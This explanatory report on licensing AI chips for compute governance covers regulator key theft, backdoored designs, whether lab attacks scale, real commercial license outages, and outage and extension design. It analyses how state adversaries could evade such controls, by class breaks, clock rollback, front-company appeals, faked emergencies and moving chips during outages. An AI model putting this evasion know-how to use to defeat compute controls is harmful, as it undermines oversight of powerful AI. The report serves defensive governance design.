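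Vendors face the same threat, and many keep signing keys in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without revealing it. Petrie recommends these for the regulator too, along with a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign. Separate keys for different batches of chips would also limit the damage from a theft. With 50 keys for 5 million chips, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips instead of all of them, though that may still be more than the licensing scheme can tolerate.

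A stolen key is hard to replace. In the firmware design, the regulator can switch to a new key through an update, but an adversary with the old key won't install it. The 2025 design builds the public key permanently into the circuit, so neither the owner nor the regulator can change it. After a theft, the chips that depend on that key would accept forged licenses for as long as they worked. Giving different blocks different keys would help if the keys were kept in different places.

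The regulator also has to avoid losing its keys. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop working. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several locations. Each extra location makes it harder to destroy every copy but gives a thief another place to try to steal one.

### Compromised designs and factories

An adversary can also try to weaken the license check before the chip is finished. ACM Queue (2020) warns that each stage of chip manufacturing (design, fabrication, and assembly and testing) offers opportunities to alter the hardware. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips, because one backdoor can spread through an entire production run. The operation might be very expensive, but compromising more chips would add almost nothing to the expense.

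Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to see whether they match it. This comparison might reveal a backdoor added at the factory, but not one hidden in the approved design, because the chips would still match the design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hidden alterations become harder to find as chips grow more complex.

Subtle weaknesses can also look like ordinary design choices. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect physical defenses to be harder to check than cryptography because the science behind them is less established.

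Under a treaty, the states that the license is meant to restrain may help design it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. The extra parts might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to build them well. A license that the United States imposed alone would need fewer of these safeguards, since China would have no official part in the design, but spies and bribed employees would still be a risk.

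### Do laboratory attacks scale?

Ansari argues that even a very capable state couldn't economically alter thousands of chips one at a time. If so, a governance license could keep leakage low even if it can be defeated in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne similarly say the system only has to make evasion cost more than it is worth to most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where imperfect verification raised the cost of cheating. That is a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after it joined.

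When each chip must be unlocked separately, the adversary's equipment limits leakage, even if the regulator can't prevent it. If a specialized machine takes a full day to unlock one chip, an adversary with 20 machines can unlock 7,300 chips a year. Unlocking 60,000 would take more than eight years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then.

But a rich adversary can buy more machines. With 200, it would unlock 60,000 chips in about ten months. If each machine cost $5 million, they would cost $1 billion in total, or about $17,000 per unlocked chip before wages. That is less than the $30,000 that a chip was worth in the first example, so the attack could be worthwhile. If each chip took ten days instead of one, the cost would be about $167,000 per chip, and only a very determined state would pay it. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the time or the cost, so the claim that the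 attack "does not scale" is a plausible guess.

Some hardware modification already happens on production lines. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Rearranging parts on a circuit board is far easier than altering circuits inside a chip, but the reports suggest that a license check that depends on a separate component on the board would offer little protection against the same workshops. O'Gara and colleagues also note that the tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper.

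The larger gap in the argument is that the laboratory work may not have to be repeated for each chip. A team might spend a year on a few chips and find a firmware flaw or a shared secret that unlocks the rest without a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne describe one such case, in which a chip depends on encrypted firmware that becomes unreadable if someone opens the enclosure. An adversary who obtained one readable copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all the chips it holds.

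Physical difficulty therefore limits leakage only if each chip has its own secrets, or no secrets worth stealing, and the attacker has to repeat the difficult work for every chip. In theory, Petrie's embedded blocks come closest to this. Even then, a regulator would have to plan separately for a class break, which could unlock an adversary's whole stock within days. The regulator might not notice at first, because chips that no longer need licenses stop requesting them, as broken and retired chips do.

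## Which commercial reliability practices still apply

When a chip stops receiving licenses, its owner may be an adversary or an honest company whose renewal has failed. Vendors have often locked out honest customers by accident. A governance licensing system would have to withstand outages like the worst of theirs, and some of their methods for preventing and repairing such faults would also work for a regulator.

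### How license checks have stopped honest users

One Friday in August 2007, Microsoft's servers began rejecting licensed copies of Windows. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that someone had accidentally sent unfinished code to the servers of Windows Genuine Advantage, the company's program for detecting unlicensed copies. Engineers reversed the change in less than 30 minutes. This fixed activation, the check on new installations, but the servers kept rejecting existing copies until the next morning, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that the failure affected fewer than 12,000 systems over almost 20 hours. Their owners lost some features and saw a message that their copy of Windows was not genuine.

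A year later, on 12 August 2008, VMware customers who had installed the latest update couldn't start virtual machines or move them between servers. Developers had mistakenly left an expiry date in the finished product, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008). Virtual machines already running kept running, according to a customer's account in eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008). It was unclear how many customers had downloaded the update, according to eWeek's *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*. VMware withdrew it and aimed to release a patch by 6 p.m. Pacific time that day. Some customers set their servers' clocks back by a day or two, although VMware warned that this could break databases and mail servers.

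The British mobile network O2 lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. *O2 network outage* (2019), an investigation report by the communications regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to an expired security certificate in software from Ericsson, O2's Swedish supplier. Such certificates are signed files that programs use to establish what they can trust. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and lasted almost 23 hours. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in phases so that returning traffic wouldn't overload the network. Ofcom considered O2's testing robust, but Ericsson had built the certificate into its software and O2 didn't know it was a risk. The same fault cut off SoftBank's customers in Japan, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*.

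The most recent large case began on the evening of 26 July 2026, when Xbox players couldn't start games they had bought. It affected a majority of players, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft explains what caused the Xbox outage* (2026). Holt's *Xbox explains what caused this week's 'unacceptable' major outage* (2026) reports that an executive blamed "a licensing service that sits outside of Xbox". Microsoft restored service after 16 hours. Games on disc failed too, although each disc carries an encrypted license so that it can work offline (Harper, *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage*, 2026). Microsoft promised a fix for the discs, but TechSpot's *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped some physical games* (2026) reports that the company had not yet found out why they failed.

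Services that issue licenses to businesses also break down:

- Revenera's *Major outage* (2025) records a failure of about eight and a half hours in a service that other vendors use to activate their products.
- Cal Poly Humboldt's *Microsoft Office 365 Activation Errors* (2026) relays a notice from Microsoft that some customers couldn't activate or renew Office licenses for almost seven hours.
- At Computers and Structures, Inc., which makes engineering software, activation failed on 2 March 2026 and was still unavailable on 6 March, according to Computers and Structures, Inc.'s *Activation and deactivation currently unavailable* (2026).

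None of these companies blamed an attacker. The cases can't show how often license checks fail, because nobody publishes a notice when a check works.

### What a lockout costs an AI cluster

Because one locked-out chip can hold up a whole training job, even a very reliable renewal system can cause frequent trouble. If each of 10,000 chips has a 0.01% chance of failing to renew, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

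1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

With weekly licenses, the job would face that risk every week. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. In a job that size, at least one renewal would almost certainly fail in each round.

Rental prices vary, but if a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that is how much it wastes each hour when it fails alone, and the waste rises to $25,000 an hour if it holds up 9,999 others. Operators can limit this by saving their progress regularly and keeping spare chips, so a single failure may delay them by only a few minutes. Spare chips don't help when the license issuer is down, because they need licenses too.

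The table applies each outage's length to 100,000 rented chips. It assumes the chips halt as soon as the issuer fails, as they would if they needed a live connection.

| Outage | Duration | Rent wasted on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Office activation, 2026 | 6.7 hours | $1.7 million |
| Revenera, 2025 | 8.5 hours | $2.1 million |
| Xbox, 2026 | 16 hours | $4 million |
| Windows validation, 2007 | 19.75 hours | $4.9 million |
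| O2, 2018 | 22.7 hours | $5.7 million |
| Computers and Structures, 2026 | at least 4 days | at least $24 million |

A full-day outage would cost $6 million, or $9.6 million if chips rented for $4 an hour. The world had 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them needed licenses, losing them all for a day would waste $1.3 billion in rent. Hospitals and companies that depend on the chips would have losses too.

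### Attacks on the issuer

Short licenses limit what an adversary can do with diverted chips, but they also make the issuer a more tempting target. A rival state, for example, could stop lawful data centers during a crisis without stealing a key or touching a chip, by keeping the regulator from issuing licenses until the current ones expire. Petrie lists cutting the network connection among the attacks a licensing system must survive. If chips hold no spare licenses, stopping all of them takes a week of disruption with seven-day licenses but only a day with daily ones.

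If each renewal depends on a location check, an attacker can attack the servers that send the pings instead. O'Gara and colleagues expect attackers to flood these servers with traffic, and recommend running many of them with strong physical and network security.

Restarts make an outage worse. In Petrie's 2025 design, a security circuit's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that restarts while the issuer is down stays off until the issuer recovers. In the VMware fault, similarly, running machines were fine but customers couldn't start new ones. If chips restart once a month on average, a one-day outage would disable about 3,300 out of 100,000 chips. An attacker who also cut a data center's power for a few seconds during the outage would disable every chip there.

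### Practices that carry over directly

Renewing well before expiry is the easiest protection against lockouts. If each renewal attempt has a 1% chance of failing and owners have time for three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. In a 10,000-chip job, a single attempt per chip would almost certainly leave at least one chip locked out, while three attempts reduce that chance to about 1%. When the issuer is down, all the attempts fail together, so the renewal window also has to be longer than the outage. A two-day window would have covered the Windows, O2 and Xbox outages, but not the Computers and Structures outage.

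Early renewal needn't give an adversary much extra time. The new license should set the meter to seven days instead of adding seven days to whatever is left. If owners renew two days before expiry, their chips always have between two and seven days left, or 4.5 on average, the same as with a seven-day license and a one-day grace period. Each chip would need about 73 renewals a year instead of 52.

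Using redundant issuers also carries over, and it fits the rule that two of three authorities must sign each license. If each authority's system is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are down only 0.03% of the time, or less than three hours a year. Requiring all three signatures would stop renewals for about 260 hours a year. The systems have to be separate, though, because an outage at a shared cloud provider could stop all three at once. *Licensing Service Update*, from the architecture software maker Graphisoft, attributes a failure of the company's licensing service to a global outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

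A manufacturer should also release new firmware in stages, as careful vendors do. It can send the new version to 1% of chips first and continue only if they keep working. If the new version halts one chip in 50, a fleet of 5 million would then lose 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. Undoing a bad release is harder on a chip. Microsoft repaired Windows activation by going back to its old code, but rollback protection can prevent a chip from running older firmware. The manufacturer can delay raising the chip's minimum version until the new firmware has proved reliable, or sign the old code again under a higher version number.

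Changes at the issuer need the same caution. On 27 August 2026, Microsoft changed a setting to block unlicensed users from Teams, its workplace chat program, but the change also blocked some licensed users. The incident lasted about nine hours, according to IsDown's *Some users with an active Microsoft Teams license* (2026).

Expiry alarms, which warn staff before a license or certificate runs out, work only for dates that somebody has recorded. Nobody at O2 could have set an alarm for a certificate they didn't know about. Engineers should therefore also run test chips with their clocks set months ahead to find forgotten dates. They should make sure that an expired certificate can't disable the updater needed to replace it, as happened to Logitech, which makes computer accessories. Logitech (2026) offered Mac users a patch in January after its apps stopped working. Because the expired certificate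 had also disabled the apps' updater, users had to download and install the patch by hand, as Cult of Mac reports. On an AI chip, the parts that accept licenses and firmware must not depend on the same certificate as the parts that do the computing.

Staff should practice recovering from outages. After the 2007 fault, Microsoft held more than a dozen "fire-drills", some without warning, according to a press report reposted by Technobash. The drills should include the backup arrangements, since these can also fail, as the Xbox discs did. They should also cover the rush of requests after an outage. Computers and Structures, Inc.'s *Azure outage affecting Cloud Key performance* (2025) describes license servers that were working again but slow, partly because of abnormally high load. A regulator in that position could first serve the chips whose licenses expire soonest.

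Clear error messages are easy to provide and save a lot of time. In 2007, the error message blamed the customer for a fault in Microsoft's servers. A developer in Germany, commenting under Microsoft's explanation, wrote that they had accused their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the license key, then spent two hours looking for help. The error message in Petrie's 2024 design could also report which test a license failed, such as the device ID or the signature, and whether the regulator had announced an outage. An attacker would learn very little from this, since Petrie has already published the tests.

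### Practices that need changes

Stored licenses, appeals and slowdowns help an adversary as well as an honest owner, so a regulator has to set tighter limits on them than a vendor would.

Stored licenses help during an outage. At Computers and Structures, products that customers had already activated kept running while activation was down. By contrast, a user on Graphisoft's forum complained that Archicad stopped as soon as it lost its connection, while other programs allowed hours or even days. A governance scheme could allow each chip one spare license that lasts two days, enough to restart the chip while the regulator repairs its systems. An adversary with 100,000 chips would get 200,000 chip-days from the spares, compared with 3 million if each spare lasted 30 days.

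Petrie's main 2025 design can't store spare licenses, because its licenses depend on fresh random numbers. One variant uses a counter in permanent memory instead. A regulator can predict the counter's next value, so it could issue a spare license in advance. But if a chip used both kinds of circuit, the random-number circuits would still need a new license from the regulator after a restart.

A vendor can settle an appeal generously because at worst it gives away some free use. A regulator might refuse an honest company because its name resembles a smuggler's, and the company needs a quick way to correct the mistake. A second authority could decide the appeal within three days while the chips ran at a tenth of their speed. If the authority missed the deadline, the chips should stay slow rather than automatically return to full speed. Otherwise an adversary could file appeals through dozens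 of front companies and wait for the authority to fall behind.

Sometimes the issuer makes the mistake. In October 2026 GoDaddy, a large American issuer of website certificates, revoked 403,643 of them because of an error in its own documentation. Browsers began warning people away from legitimate sites, including government ones (Antipov, *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, 2026). One customer, a retail software company, described the revocation as "purely a compliance issue" with no security breach (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026). A chip regulator that finds a flaw in its own paperwork should issue replacements before it withdraws anything, provided the chips and their owners have passed the usual checks.

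If enforcement slows a chip instead of halting it, the slowdown also has to be much harsher than the reduced functionality used in commercial licensing. The Windows users who failed validation in 2007 lost visual effects and some other features but could otherwise keep working, which an adversary would gladly accept.

### Practices that do not carry over

Microsoft designed Windows Genuine Advantage to pass every copy if its servers were down. This makes sense for a vendor, because an outage affects many honest customers and a pirate gains only some free use. The design didn't help in 2007, because the servers were still running but returned wrong results. On an AI chip, the same design would defeat the license, since an adversary could unplug the network cable and run the chip indefinitely. A chip that can't reach the issuer should finish its current allowance, use its spare allowance, and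 then stop or slow down.

Unlimited offline use has the same flaw. Honest owners who need to keep their chips disconnected can receive licenses by courier, so isolation doesn't justify a license that never expires.

When their systems fail, vendors can also rely on the customer's own count and correct the bill later. A regulator can't do this, because a later payment can't undo the computing that diverted chips have already done.

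### An outage under a governance license

Some VMware customers got their servers working by setting the clock back, and some Logitech users did the same with their Macs. An adversary would try this too, so a license with an end date has to block it. That leaves honest owners without a workaround when a fault occurs, so they need an official remedy. An emergency extension would give their chips extra time when the regulator can't process normal renewals.

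Suppose 5 million chips run on seven-day licenses that owners renew two days before they expire, and each chip also has a spare two-day license. On a Monday morning, a fault in software that all three authorities use stops them from signing licenses. Most chips keep running until Friday. After that, another million stop each day, until all have stopped by Wednesday of the following week. A million idle chips cost $60 million a day in rent.

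Some chips stop sooner because a restart erases whatever was on their meters. If chips restart once a month on average, about 167,000 restart each day. A chip that restarts on Monday has only its spare left and stops on Wednesday, so the authorities have about two days to repair the fault or issue an extension.

The three authorities should make that decision themselves, with two signatures required as usual. A chipmaker might act faster, but it has a financial interest in keeping its customers running. Each authority would need a backup signing device that doesn't use the failed software. At 1,000 signatures a second, one device could sign licenses for all 5 million chips in about 83 minutes. For Petrie's 2025 design, which has 1,000 circuits per chip, the same device would take 58 days. The authorities would then need many devices or would have to serve only the chips about to stop.

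The extension should be an ordinary license with a short allowance. When asked during the 2008 outage whether it could quickly open a backdoor in its license check, VMware replied, "There is no licensing backdoor in our code." AI chips should not have one either. A command that made chips skip the check would be useful in an emergency, but an adversary who learned to send it could bypass the check on every such chip.

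The extension should go only to chips that had a valid license when the outage began, passed their latest location check, and don't belong to an owner under investigation. The authorities need an up-to-date copy of the list of these chips, stored where the outage won't affect it. Without it, they would have to extend every license, including those they had just decided not to renew.

Some diverted chips would be on the list anyway, because nobody had yet noticed they were missing. The table shows how much an adversary with 100,000 of these chips could compute during the extension.

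| Length of extension | Extra operations |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 7 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 10^26 |

A two-day extension would have been enough for most of the outages described above, and the authorities could grant another two days if the repair took longer. Each extension should require a new decision. A single 30-day extension would avoid repeated decisions, but it would give the adversary enough time for one very large training run.

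One way an adversary could exploit the arrangement is to move chips during the outage, when location checks might also be down. Each chip would then have 8.5 days left on average, counting the license, the spare and one extension. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Running the location servers separately from the signing systems would make this harder, because the authorities could require a fresh location check before granting an extension.

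It could also repeatedly cause outages itself. This would gain it nothing on chips whose licenses the authorities had already refused to renew, since those chips aren't on the list. On chips the authorities still trusted, it would gain only the time until they could check them again. A limit of six extension days per chip per year would cap that gain. After that, the authorities could extend a license only if an inspector had recently seen the chip. The drawback is that some honest owners would also reach the limit in a long attack.

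The third way is to invent a local emergency. An owner calls the regulator, reports that a fire has destroyed its network equipment, and asks for two more days. The regulator's staff can't confirm this as easily as an outage of their own servers. They should be slower to grant individual requests than general ones and ask for signed attestations from the chips, delivered by courier if necessary.

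### Why reliability allows stricter enforcement

A grace period has to be long enough for honest owners to repair a failed renewal. If some repairs take two weeks, a regulator will be under pressure to allow 14 days. With seven-day licenses and no spares, 100,000 chips that the regulator refused to renew would run for an average of 17.5 more days, enough for 6 × 10^25 operations. If better equipment and practice cut the longest repairs to two days, the regulator could shorten the grace period to two days as well. The refused chips would then run for an average of 5.5 more days and perform 1.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a third as many.

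Reliability also makes a failed renewal stronger evidence of diversion. Suppose 5 million chips renew every week and 500 diverted ones fail because they can't pass a location check. If 0.1% of renewals also fail for innocent reasons, the regulator sees about 5,500 failures, and only 9% involve diverted chips. It can't inspect every site, and it would be unfair to assume that every owner had diverted chips. If innocent failures fall to 0.001%, there are about 550 failures, and 91% involve diverted chips. The regulator could then investigate every failure and demand an explanation within two days.

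O'Gara and colleagues list false positives in location checks among the open research questions because they could disrupt honest users. Reducing them would help enforcement as much as industry, though it is usually presented as a benefit to industry. Commercial vendors have the same incentive to reduce false positives, since a stricter check is more likely to pay for itself if it causes fewer false lockouts.

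Nobody knows the failure rate for AI chip licenses, because nobody has run such a scheme at scale. A regulator could begin with a trial in which failed renewals produced only a warning, then introduce a 14-day grace period and shorten it as the measured failure rate fell. The license would not stop anyone from using a chip during the trial, so the regulator would have to decide in advance how long the trial could last.
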